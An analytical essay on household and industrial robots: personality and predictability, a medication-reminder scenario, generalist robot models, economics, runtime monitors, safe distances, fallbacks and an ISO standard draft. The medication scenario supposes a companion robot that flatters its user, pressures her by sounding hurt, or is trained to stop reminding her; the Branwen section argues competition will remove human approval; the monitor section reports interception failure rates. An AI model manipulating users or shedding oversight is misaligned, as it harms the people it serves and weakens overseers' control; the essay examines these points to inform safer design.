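The best design argument for personality is that it lets a lay user predict what a robot will do. An owner who knows that her robot dog is clingy can guess that it will follow her into the kitchen and get underfoot, even if she knows nothing about its software. This matters more as robots come to rely on learned policies, because their makers have no complete list of rules to give the user. Breazeal made a similar argument that people cannot teach a robot well without a good mental model of how it learns, and that its expressions help them form one. She told MIT News that HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, was eerie because it was only a glowing red light with no feedback about what it was thinking.

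A robot's expressions help people predict its behaviour only if they depend on its internal processing. Leonardo's software scored each object in view by its colour, distance and movement, by what the robot was searching for, and by where the person was pointing or looking. The robot then looked at the object with the highest score, so anyone who saw it look at a blue block learned that the block had scored highest. If a companion robot that uses a language model says it is worried about its owner's cough, the sentence may come only from its persona and a prediction of what would suit the conversation. A warm manner produced this way can be consistent and still not indicate what the robot will do if its owner collapses.

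Critics reply that a personality can suggest abilities the robot lacks. Nyholm reports that they have accused Hanson Robotics of presenting its humanoid robot Sophia as far more intelligent than it is. Darling regarded Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia in 2017 as "basically a publicity stunt". An owner can also overestimate a robot that its maker hasn't hyped. If it remembers her birthday, she may assume it will remember her allergy, and if it asks after her health every morning, she may expect it to notice a stroke. These abilities would usually go together in a person, but a robot may need separate software for each, and some of that software may never have been written.

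The reply makes the designer's job harder, but it does not defeat the argument from predictability. People infer hidden abilities from visible behaviour, so a robot's character has to fit its weaknesses as well as its strengths. A robot with poor speech recognition ought to seem hard of hearing. Kismet came close to this standard. Its designers modelled its responses on an infant's, and its expressions led people to keep the interaction simple enough for it to follow. A company that wants to sell a charming and capable companion has less reason to show the robot's limits in this way.

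### "I don't want my medicine"

Imagine a woman of 80 who lives alone and takes a blood-pressure tablet at eight every morning. One day, she says, "I don't want my medicine."

A plain reminder device has a clock, a buzzer and a locked tray. At eight it buzzes and opens one compartment. If the tablet is still in the tray at half past eight, the device sends the user's daughter a message. It works the same way every day, and anyone can check that it does. But it has no microphone, so the user can't tell it that the tablets make her dizzy. She can also tip the tablet down the sink, and her daughter will see a record of a dose taken.

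A companion robot with a language model and a memory can ask her why. If she says she feels dizzy, and a note from Tuesday contains the same complaint, the robot can mention both and offer to ring the pharmacist. It can also raise the subject again after breakfast, when she is usually in a better mood. The social autonomy that Dumouchel and Damiano describe would permit this sort of adjustment, and a good human carer would do much the same.

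Each of these abilities brings a risk. The note may be wrong, or may concern a different tablet. A model that tends to agree with its user may tell her that one missed dose won't matter. The robot may also press her too hard by saying it will be sad if she refuses, when the decision is hers. If it passes on her reasons to her daughter, it may disclose something she thought she was telling a friend. If it learns from praise and correction, she may train it to stop reminding her by snapping at it after every reminder and petting it when it keeps quiet.

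Nyholm describes a similar case, adapted from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in which a care robot gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print under which customers use the robot at their own risk.

A designer could avoid some of these failures by keeping the schedule, the dose and the message to the daughter under rules that no conversation can change. The personality would then affect only how and when the robot raises the subject, and what it asks. The robot could offer to call the pharmacist but could not tell the patient that skipping a tablet is safe. It could still pressure her by sounding hurt, even while following every rule about doses.

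## The case for general-purpose robots that act on their own

Neither the reminder device nor the companion robot can pick up a pill that has rolled under the bed, change the sheets or carry the washing downstairs, and nobody is likely to design a separate machine for every job in one woman's flat. People who want general-purpose robots would give her one machine that follows an instruction such as "tidy the bedroom" in a room its makers have never seen, and works out its own movements without anyone approving them.

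### From pictures to movements

Most of today's generalist robots use a design that Google introduced in July 2023 with RT-2, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly produces robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a Coca-Cola can on a counter with framed photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did so even though she appeared nowhere in its robot data, because the model had learned what she looked like from the internet and how to move a can from the robot data.

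Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, later co-founded Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains such models for other firms' robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company's recent model works.

1. Up to four cameras supply the current view and as many as six earlier frames each, taken a second apart. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints.
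2. A text prompt gives the overall task, such as peeling vegetables, and the next step, such as picking up the peeler. Either a separate model or a person chooses the next step.
3. An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should see once that step has gone well. It draws a new one when the step changes, or after four seconds.
4. A large network interprets the pictures and text. A smaller one starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 consecutive movement commands.

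Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so each run of 50 covers one second of movement. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a newer run based on more recent pictures. It never computes the whole sequence of movements needed to make a bed. Depending on the prompt, the same network can direct a robot to make espresso, build a cardboard box or replace a bin bag.

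Engineers train the network to make the recorded movements more probable, given the accompanying pictures and text. Many of the recordings show clumsy or failed attempts, so Ai and colleagues label each one with its speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is in use, its prompt always specifies quality five and no mistakes.

A generalist robot could also be built from simpler parts. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a general vision-language model to a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. In a kitchen it had never seen, their humanoid cleared away cartons and coffee bags, and fetched medicine that was out of view when the user asked for it. Engineers can list such a robot's skills, but not every order in which the model might use them. Two errands in one kitchen give little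 idea of how often the system would fail.

### What the builders argue

The builders' first argument is that nobody can specify in advance everything a robot will encounter in a home. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the chief executive of the American humanoid maker Figure, who says the choice is between millions of different robots for unique tasks and one humanoid that can do them all. A factory can rearrange its floor around a machine and keep it that way, but the research organisation Epoch AI points out that nobody wants to retrain a home robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. Small workshops whose orders keep changing have a similar problem, because they can't justify a custom assembly line for each product.

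They also argue that building separate machines duplicates engineering work. Physical Intelligence claims in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that a general model substantially reduces the data and effort needed for each new task or robot. Customers upload recordings of their task, and the company trains the model further and runs it for them. Nakamura reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026) that Weave uses the company's AI to fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and that Ultra, which packs warehouse orders, is also a partner. Both companies still have to connect the model to their machines, test it on site and deal with its failures.

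The strongest technical support for this argument is that one model can now match several specialised models. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with versions of earlier models that the company had trained separately for espresso, boxes, laundry and other tasks. π0.7 performed about as well on every task and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. They also had it fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which they had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who were also new to folding with those arms.

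The third argument is that wider use produces data that improves the model for everyone. Ai and colleagues tested part of this by training versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their T-shirt recordings, and on all of them. The model kept improving as they added data of lower average quality, provided the recordings had quality labels; without labels, more data could make the model worse. Removing the most varied fifth of the data also hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth. Robots in thousands of homes would produce varied, mediocre data like this. But the company still needs people to label the mistakes, and the experiments don't show how much another thousand homes would add.

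All of these sources have money at stake. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company is seeking at least $1 billion from investors, so its value depends on what they expect its models to do. Figure needs customers for its humanoids, and Google's researchers were assessing their employer's model. These interests are a reason to want outside tests, but they don't make the published comparisons false.

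### How many tasks pay for a general robot?

Whether a general robot is cheaper depends mainly on how many tasks the buyer has. In this example, which uses invented prices, a specialised cell (a fixed robot with its own gripper and program) costs $100,000 for each task. A general robot costs $150,000, plus $20,000 to adapt it to each task. Each task given to the general robot saves $80,000 compared with buying another cell, so the total savings exceed the robot's $150,000 price from the second task onwards.

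If the general robot works at a third of the cell's speed, the buyer needs three of them to get the same output. They cost $450,000, but they share one model, so adapting them still costs $20,000 per task. The break-even point is now 450 ÷ 80, or about 5.6 tasks, so the general robots are cheaper only if the buyer has at least six tasks.

| Tasks | Specialised cells | One general robot | Three slower general robots |
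|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $170,000 | $470,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $190,000 | $490,000 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |
| 6 | $600,000 | $270,000 | $570,000 |

These figures assume that the tasks can take turns on the same robots. Three slow robots do only as much work as one cell, so all six tasks must fit within one cell's working time. Sharing robots suits a workshop that fills jars on Monday and packs gift boxes on Tuesday, or one that changes its product every year and would otherwise scrap a cell each time. If all six tasks had to run at once, the workshop would need 18 general robots, which would cost $2.82 million, compared with $600,000 for six cells.

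The result also depends on the cost of teaching each new task. If that cost were $80,000 instead of $20,000, a single general robot would be cheaper only from the eighth task, and three slow ones only from the twenty-third. The business case therefore relies heavily on the claim that a general model needs little extra training. The calculation leaves out maintenance, breakages and the wages of anyone who watches the robots.

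### Advice and action

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, gives a different reason to expect machines that act on their own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to advice, which people would check and carry out. Branwen argues that competition will undermine any such arrangement because people want results. For example, a driver wants to reach her destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that.

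When a person has to approve each action, approval also becomes the slowest step as the robot improves. If a robot takes 30 seconds to pick an item and a person takes ten seconds to approve it, each item takes 40 seconds. A robot three times as fast cuts the total to 20 seconds, half of it spent on approval, and no further improvement in the robot can bring it below ten. The owner therefore has more incentive to remove the person as the robot improves.

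Branwen adds that systems which act will also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. A robot that keeps missing a cup handle can try approaching it from the other side, whereas a system that only gives advice has to wait for somebody else to try. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so in principle it can always do at least as well as the adviser. This assumes, as Branwen acknowledges, that the agent can learn when not to act, and a robot may learn that by breaking things.

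The argument is persuasive for high-speed trading, one of Branwen's examples, where waiting for a human costs money. It is weaker for a present-day household robot that spends two minutes on a shirt, since waiting a few seconds for approval hardly matters. The bigger cost for these robots is paying someone to stay and watch. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the move to autonomy. A hospital might reasonably accept slower deliveries if a wrong one could kill a patient.

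Branwen's "tool AI" needs human approval to act, but a tool-like robot may not. A robot arm that repeats the same weld all day is a tool in Bryson's sense, even though nobody approves each weld. Branwen's argument supports removing human approval, but it gives no reason to prefer a robot that does many tasks to one that does a single task.

The argument also implies that supervisors will eventually do more harm than good. In chess, people improved on their programs' choices until about 2007, after which human mistakes increasingly decided games. Anthropic, which sells language models, found something similar when it tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action policy. The pair did worse than the policy alone, although the best supervisors came close. On tasks that the policy could not do by itself, however, the strongest language models improved the result. Supervision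 therefore seems most useful when a robot faces tasks it cannot handle alone, as a general-purpose robot in an unfamiliar house often will.

### What robots could do in 2026

In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks. For each one, it assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial production | Picking varied goods in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
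| Pilot deployment | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Reasonably reliable in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

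Most commercially successful robots are specialised machines. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles thousands of kinds of goods, but it works in an area closed to people and calls for human help when it cannot handle an item. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. Moving around is easier to automate than handling objects, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

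Epoch AI supports the builders on one point, reporting that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly trained model. The Toyota Research Institute took such a model, trained it further on particular tasks, and compared it with models trained on a single task in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. This is good evidence for starting with broad training, but the model still needed the further training. Epoch AI considers transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and advises readers not to assume a robot can do this unless the company has shown it.

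Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks in the review. Epoch AI considers this a lesser problem, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at a third of human speed, a robot does in 20 hours what a person does in less than seven, and at a tenth, what a person does in two. This may be enough for a family that is out all day, but working long hours gives the robot no advantage over a specialised cell, which can also run at night.

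The evidence for transfer has improved since February. In April, Ai and colleagues reported that their model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They caution that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are really new. The robot also needed help with longer chores. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a model to give the steps, and the robot did about as well with that model as with the human coach.

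In September Figure reported testing its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes excluded from its training data. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. It completed the whole task 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of human behaviour. No independent reviewers have checked the company's figures. The improvement strongly supports broad training, but an owner would still find almost half of the jobs unfinished or badly done.

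Other reports from 2026 are less encouraging. Understanding AI (2026) describes a Galbot robot that took boxes off the shelves of a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot needed about 40 seconds per box, and Galbot had to retrain it for every new item. The company says newer installations are twice as fast. In January the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of chores for robots, such as hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. By September, Understanding AI knew of nobody who had announced a solution to any of them.

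The 88% failure rate in Ticong's (2026) *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* comes from Stanford's AI Index. It isn't comparable with Figure's 44% failure rate, because such an average depends on which tasks it includes. Long chores are especially hard because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step chore only about 36% of the time.

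### Who is steering?

A video of a robot doing housework is poor evidence of autonomy unless its maker says who or what controlled the robot. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that people controlled part of the robots' work remotely and that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. The event showed that Tesla's hardware could serve a drink but provided little evidence about the software.

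Robot makers still don't consistently say whether the robots in their videos are acting on their own. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the small website Token Runner's survey of ten videos from robot makers, found three that the maker described as autonomous, all from Figure. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. The labels are the makers' own claims, and a robot in an unlabelled video may still have been acting autonomously.

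The robot company 1X openly says that people sometimes control its humanoid, NEO, remotely. NEO costs about $20,000 and does basic chores by itself. For other chores, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it using a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person controlled every movement, and the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment. The remote sessions also provide training data, so the customer helps to train the robot while letting a stranger see inside the house.

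A company can sell work done by remotely operated robots. World Journal's *機器人學家務仍靠真人手把手教*, a translated Los Angeles Times report, describes a demonstration by the cleaning company Gatsby in which operators in Mexico steered a robot around an American home. A buyer may be satisfied with a clean kitchen whether or not the robot acts on its own. But the operators' wages belong in the break-even calculation, and their success is not evidence that a learned policy could do the job.

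### Dexterity without touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades at MIT and in his own companies, doubts that humanoids will learn to use their hands well from video. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already found good ways to prepare each kind of data. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into short frames and frequency bands before any learning begins. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.

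Brooks considers it "pure fantasy" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and he describes a video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles and takes four times as long. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it isn't building humanoids.

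Holson, who worked with Brooks, has since changed his mind about part of this. In 2025 he published an earlier list of 15 chores that he thought would require advances beyond vision and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within months. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the company's robots did both using cameras alone.

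This is limited evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. The robots succeeded about 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match too. Vision may be able to replace touch with some loss of speed and reliability, which more data could reduce. Physical Intelligence's robots also learned those chores from people who steered them through hundreds of attempts, whereas Brooks mainly criticises training on videos of human hands.

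Handling cloth takes little precision, so Figure's results with beds and towels don't settle the matter. Holson estimated that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel. A robot with that accuracy could help the 80-year-old woman in her flat by changing sheets and carrying washing, even if it could not reliably get one small tablet out of a blister pack.

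## The case for autonomy within fixed limits

A robot that can change sheets but can't reliably get a tablet out of a blister pack is still worth selling, provided its maker promises only that it will change sheets and stops it from trying to handle tablets. Supporters of bounded autonomy want robots to work this way because they think limits make testing finite, failures recoverable and promises to customers enforceable.

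Erik Nieves, a co-founder of Plus One Robotics, favours the slogan "Robots work. People rule." His company sells software for robot arms that pick parcels, and when the software can't find a good place to grip, a remote worker looks at an image and chooses one. Shao Tianlan, the founder of Mech-Mind, compares robots with cars and chainsaws, which are useful despite their dangers. According to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'*, he wants clear boundaries and rules, and he thinks companies can deploy hundreds of millions of useful robots before humanoids are ready to mix with the general public. Both companies sell mainly to warehouses and factories, where limits are easiest to impose.

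### What a buyer gets from limits

*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* offers rules for robots sold to customers rather than those built for laboratory demonstrations. Buyers expect a robot to do what its appearance suggests, so it should look no more capable than it is. Nobody expects a Roomba, a flat disc with a handle, to climb stairs or clean windows. A robot that shares a space with people must not stop them from doing what they need to do, especially when it fails. After its first laboratory demonstration, a new technique needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time, and each additional nine of reliability takes another ten years.

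Brooks's last rule is based on long experience rather than a data set, and it favours his company, which sells wheeled warehouse robots. But the quick successes of Physical Intelligence's demonstrations don't refute it, because the rule concerns the time after a demonstration. The difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability is large in practice. A hospital robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would fail twice a day at 99%, and once every five days at 99.9%.

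A maker can test for that level of reliability if the job is narrow enough. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 test trips in a row without a failure. A robot that failed once in 1,000 trips on average would manage this only about 5% of the time, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. At 200 trips a day, the maker can therefore be fairly confident after 15 days that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take ten times as long.

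This reasoning holds only if the test trips resemble the trips customers will ask for. Night-time deliveries of sealed boxes among 12 fixed stations are much alike, but requests to tidy a ward vary so much that 3,000 successes might be a poor guide to the next attempt, and the maker would not know which variations it had missed.

Even a small operating domain leaves room for surprises. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks points to the "long tail" of rare events on ordinary roads, such as wind-borne tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam. He argues that engineers will spend decades finding and fixing such cases unless they limit the conditions in which their systems operate. A hospital corridor at night is easier to limit in this way than a road, although a visitor could still let go of a bunch of balloons there. A finite amount of testing within fixed limits can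 establish a failure rate for a stated job, but it can't prove that nothing unforeseen will happen.

Limits also make the contract easier to check. A supplier can promise that the robot will move sealed boxes among the 12 stations between ten at night and six in the morning, with 99.9% of trips needing no help from staff, and the hospital can check this against the robot's log at the end of the month. If the supplier instead promised a robot that "keeps the ward running smoothly", the two sides could disagree about whether it did.

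### Writing and enforcing the limits

The designer of such a robot starts by defining its operating domain in terms that software can check, such as "fewer than five people within six metres" rather than "not too crowded". That limit is usable if the sensors can count people reliably in dim light. The designer also has to decide how the robot will recognise conditions that its sensors don't measure well, such as a wet floor, or require staff to report them.

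The next step is to list what the robot may do. This is safer than listing what it may not do, because any action that nobody thought of is then forbidden by default. The delivery robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres a second, call a lift, and unlock its drawer for a named recipient's badge. Hardware can enforce some limits without software. For example, if a motor is too weak to crush a hand, no command from a learned policy can make it do so.

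A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler system, checks each action the robot proposes and overrides any that would break a limit. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that engineers have not fully verified with a more trustworthy one that can take over. Engineers can examine a short program that compares a speed with a limit, even though they may never be able to examine everything a large neural network might do.

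Qin and colleagues built a monitoring layer that controls whether an action may start, monitors it while it runs, begins a recovery when something goes wrong and lets a person take over. In 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed after a permitted action had begun, it reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Systems that checked actions only beforehand blocked unauthorised ones about as well, but they detected none of the violations that developed during execution, compared with 61.3% for the new layer.

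The researchers tested their own design and used no physical robot, but their results still give a good reason to keep checking after a robot starts to move. The results also make it hard to justify relying on the monitor alone, since it missed nearly four in ten of the violations that arose on the way. Rules about speed and distance are comparatively easy, but a monitor's ability to recognise semantic dangers, such as peanuts on the tray of a patient with an allergy, depends on learned behaviour as much as on limits.

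### Recovering from small failures

Early detection is valuable because errors accumulate in long tasks, such as household chores. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

Now suppose the robot detects every failed step, returns to a safe position and tries once more with the same chance of success. A step then fails for good only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps, and the robot completes the whole task 99.5% of the time. If it detects only 60% of its failures, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Without retries, reaching 99.5% would require each step to be 99.99% reliable, which by Brooks's rule would take decades longer.

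The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a failed attempt does no damage, but often neither is true. A robot that fails to grip a box because of glare from a window will probably fail again a second later, and a robot that drops a glass of water can't try again with the same glass. Limits on the robot's tasks can make its mistakes easier to undo, which is one reason to let it carry sealed boxes before it carries open drinks.

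### Keeping a distance

A monitor can enforce a minimum distance from people with a single inequality:

v ≤ a(d − d_min)

Here v is the speed at which the robot approaches a person, d is the distance between them, d_min is the distance the robot must keep, and a sets how gradually it slows down. With a = 1 per second and d_min = 0.5 metres, the robot may approach a stationary person at up to 1.5 metres a second when it is 2 metres away and up to 0.3 metres a second when it is 0.8 metres away, and it must stop at 0.5 metres.

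The rule works because the robot's maximum approach speed falls in proportion to the spare distance left. If the robot starts 2 metres away and always drives as fast as the rule allows, its 1.5 metres of spare distance shrink to 0.55 metres after one second and 0.2 metres after two, but never reach zero. Engineers call the general method a control barrier function, and they can add the inequality to a robot whose ordinary movements come from a learned policy. The monitor reduces the robot's speed only when it would exceed the limit.

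If the person walks towards the robot, the gap closes at the sum of their speeds. The robot's speed limit is then a(d − d_min) minus the person's walking speed. An ordinary walking pace of 1.2 metres a second lowers that limit substantially.

| Distance | Robot's limit if the person stands still | Robot's limit if the person approaches at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s forwards | 0.3 m/s forwards |
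| 1.7 m | 1.2 m/s forwards | Stationary |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s forwards | Must back away at 0.9 m/s |
| 0.5 m | Stationary | Must back away at 1.2 m/s |

A robot can't keep its distance from an approaching person if there is a wall behind it or if it reverses more slowly than the person walks. No setting of a or d_min will fix this, because the person controls part of the closing speed. A maker can honestly promise that the robot will be still by the time someone reaches it, but not that everyone will stay half a metre away.

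The formula also assumes that the robot measures distances perfectly and changes speed at once. Suppose the robot treats the approaching person as stationary and drives at 1.5 metres a second from 2 metres away. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres a second squared, the two will collide before it stops. The gap shrinks by 0.81 metres during the reaction time, leaving 1.19 metres, but it would shrink by another 1.46 metres during braking. A working system has to add the distance closed during the delay and braking, as well as the sensor error, to the minimum distance, and each addition makes the robot stop sooner.

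### Stopping, and asking for help

Engineers often choose stopping as the fallback, and for a slow machine on wheels it usually prevents the worst injuries. But a robot that stops in the wrong place can still do harm. Brooks describes hospital robots that block nurses pushing a critically ill patient to treatment, and others that wait in front of lift doors. Driverless cars in San Francisco sometimes could not handle the scene of a fire and stopped on top of the hoses. A human driver would have responded to a shout, but the firefighters had no way to move the cars or communicate with them.

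The fallback therefore has to include a place to stop. A delivery robot might pull into the nearest alcove or against a wall, and have brakes that any nurse can release to push it aside. The Roomba's handle is a simpler way to let people move the robot. Brooks would still consider frequent use of the emergency stop a design failure, because a customer who feels the need to press it has lost confidence in the machine.

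Once the robot is safe, it can pass the problem to a person. A company's labour costs depend heavily on how many robots each supervisor can serve. If a robot runs unaided for N minutes and then needs help for I minutes, each cycle lasts N + I minutes and takes I minutes of the supervisor's time. One supervisor can therefore serve at most (N + I)/I robots. With 18 minutes of independent work and two minutes of help, the maximum is ten.

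The supervisor could reach that maximum only if no two robots needed help at once, but real requests overlap. If requests arrive at random and the times vary as queueing models usually assume, with the same averages, each robot waits about four minutes for two minutes of help. On average, seven and a half of the ten robots are working at any moment, compared with nine if none had to wait. With six robots per supervisor, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half, and five of the six are working.

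Some requests also come in clusters. A fire alarm might stop all ten robots at once, and the last would wait 18 minutes before the supervisor looked at it. Its fallback has to remain safe for that long, and stopping in a corridor may not be safe during an evacuation. These calculations also leave out the supervisor's errors, which depend on how well people pay attention to machines that seldom need intervention.

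Companies have an incentive to hide how often they provide help. Brooks claims that remote staff were assisting both of the large driverless fleets then in San Francisco every couple of minutes. At that rate, if each request took one minute, a supervisor could serve three cars. He also says that at a chain of shops without checkouts, each customer took up an hour or more of remote workers' time. He gives no supporting data in the essay for either claim, but they suggest that buyers should ask for N and I, and that a supplier that calls its robots autonomous should be willing to state them.

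### When stopping makes the robot fall

Unlike a wheeled cart, a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright because its motors must keep correcting its balance. An emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore make a heavy robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that moves goods in factories and warehouses. Early versions had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Later versions carried a dedicated safety computer on board, which could step in when the main control system made a bad decision. They also had a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting its power. Agility still did not consider this enough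 to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers.

In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, which it built to work near people without barriers. If the robot detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stands still. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit, the Italian site TecnoAndroid reports. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, wanted a graded response instead of a shutdown that requires someone to restart the robot. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that triggers these movements. This controller is a runtime monitor with more responses available than "go" and "stop".

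Digit 5 crouches because it would release less energy in a fall from a lower height. It weighs 129 kilograms, so if its centre of mass is about a metre above the floor when it stands, a fall would release roughly 1,270 joules. A fall from half that height would release half as much, and once the robot has settled into a stable seat, it no longer has to balance. The crouch may also help workers by showing them that the robot has detected somebody, much as Breazeal's robots showed people what they were attending to. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the robot as cowering "in apparent fear", although fear does not cause the movement.

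Crouching, however, takes time and working motors. If crouching took two seconds, the robot would have to start when a person walking towards it was at least 2.4 metres away. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, told the British engineering institution IMechE that when Digit trips while its systems are working properly, it puts out its arms to catch itself as a person would. It could not do that, or crouch, after a total loss of power. Crouching is a good fallback when a person approaches, but a broken robot needs a different one, such as legs that lock or collapse slowly without power.

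Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines. Buyers with flat floors can avoid much of this problem by choosing wheels. Those who want legs will have to wait for evidence, because Agility expects to give customers early access to its robot in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year. The company also has strong reasons to persuade investors that its robots can work near people without barriers. It is preparing to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion, after a year in which it took in about $1.8 million and had an operating loss of $140 million.

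### A standard in draft

No international safety standard for balancing robots is available for certification yet, but ISO, the international standards body, is drafting one, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines these machines by their "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged machines and balancing robots on wheels, so a company can't avoid the standard by arguing that its product isn't a humanoid.

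The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, and it would also leave out a hospital corridor full of visitors. It deals with the robot itself, while a second part will cover how a customer integrates the robot into a particular job. It addresses the robot's intended use and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part by early 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. By June 2026 ISO had opened a consultation on a committee draft. In September the draft was still in committee review, and 89 national members had yet to vote on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3, told ZDNet Korea that the group aims to publish the standard in about May 2028. If both schedules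 hold, Digit 5 will go on general sale several months before the standard that best fits it is published.

Agility is helping to write the standard. Its engineers know more than most about how such robots fall, but they have an interest in requirements that Digit can meet. Franklin pointed out that standards are not laws, but that companies have little choice but to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification. Until then, a buyer of a balancing robot has to judge the maker's safety case or keep the robot fenced off from people.

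### The price of caution

Every limit reduces output. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. Removing the walls saves that space but reduces the time the robots can work. If 20 people an hour pass close to a robot and it pauses for 30 seconds each time, it loses ten minutes of every hour. If it also needs half a minute to crouch and stand up again each time, it loses 20 minutes, which may make a robot that looked profitable behind a fence unprofitable.

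Better sensors can reduce the speed a robot gives up for safety. Mantis Robotics (2026) claims that its MR-1 robot arm, which is certified under two established safety standards, removes the trade-off between safety and speed. The arm detects objects within its range and adjusts its speed as they approach. The certificates support the safety claim, but the productivity claim comes from the seller. An arm bolted to a bench also has an easier task than Digit, because it can slow down or stop without falling over.

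People who are held responsible for lost output will be tempted to defeat the limits. A shift manager who has missed a target can cover a sensor, prop open a gate or mark an aisle in the software as closed to pedestrians when it isn't. Drivers have hung weights on steering wheels to make driver-assistance systems detect hands that weren't there. The danger is greatest when most stops are false alarms, because staff then see the limit as a constant interruption that protects nobody. A robot with slightly looser limits that workers leave alone could injure fewer people than one with stricter limits that they switch off, although only injury records could show whether it does.

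Designers can make limits harder to bypass by locking the settings and recording every change. But a wrong setting that staff can't change is frustrating, and can be dangerous if a nurse needs to override it to clear a corridor. The sensible compromise is to let staff make the robot more cautious or push it out of the way at any time, but require the maker's approval before anyone makes it less cautious.

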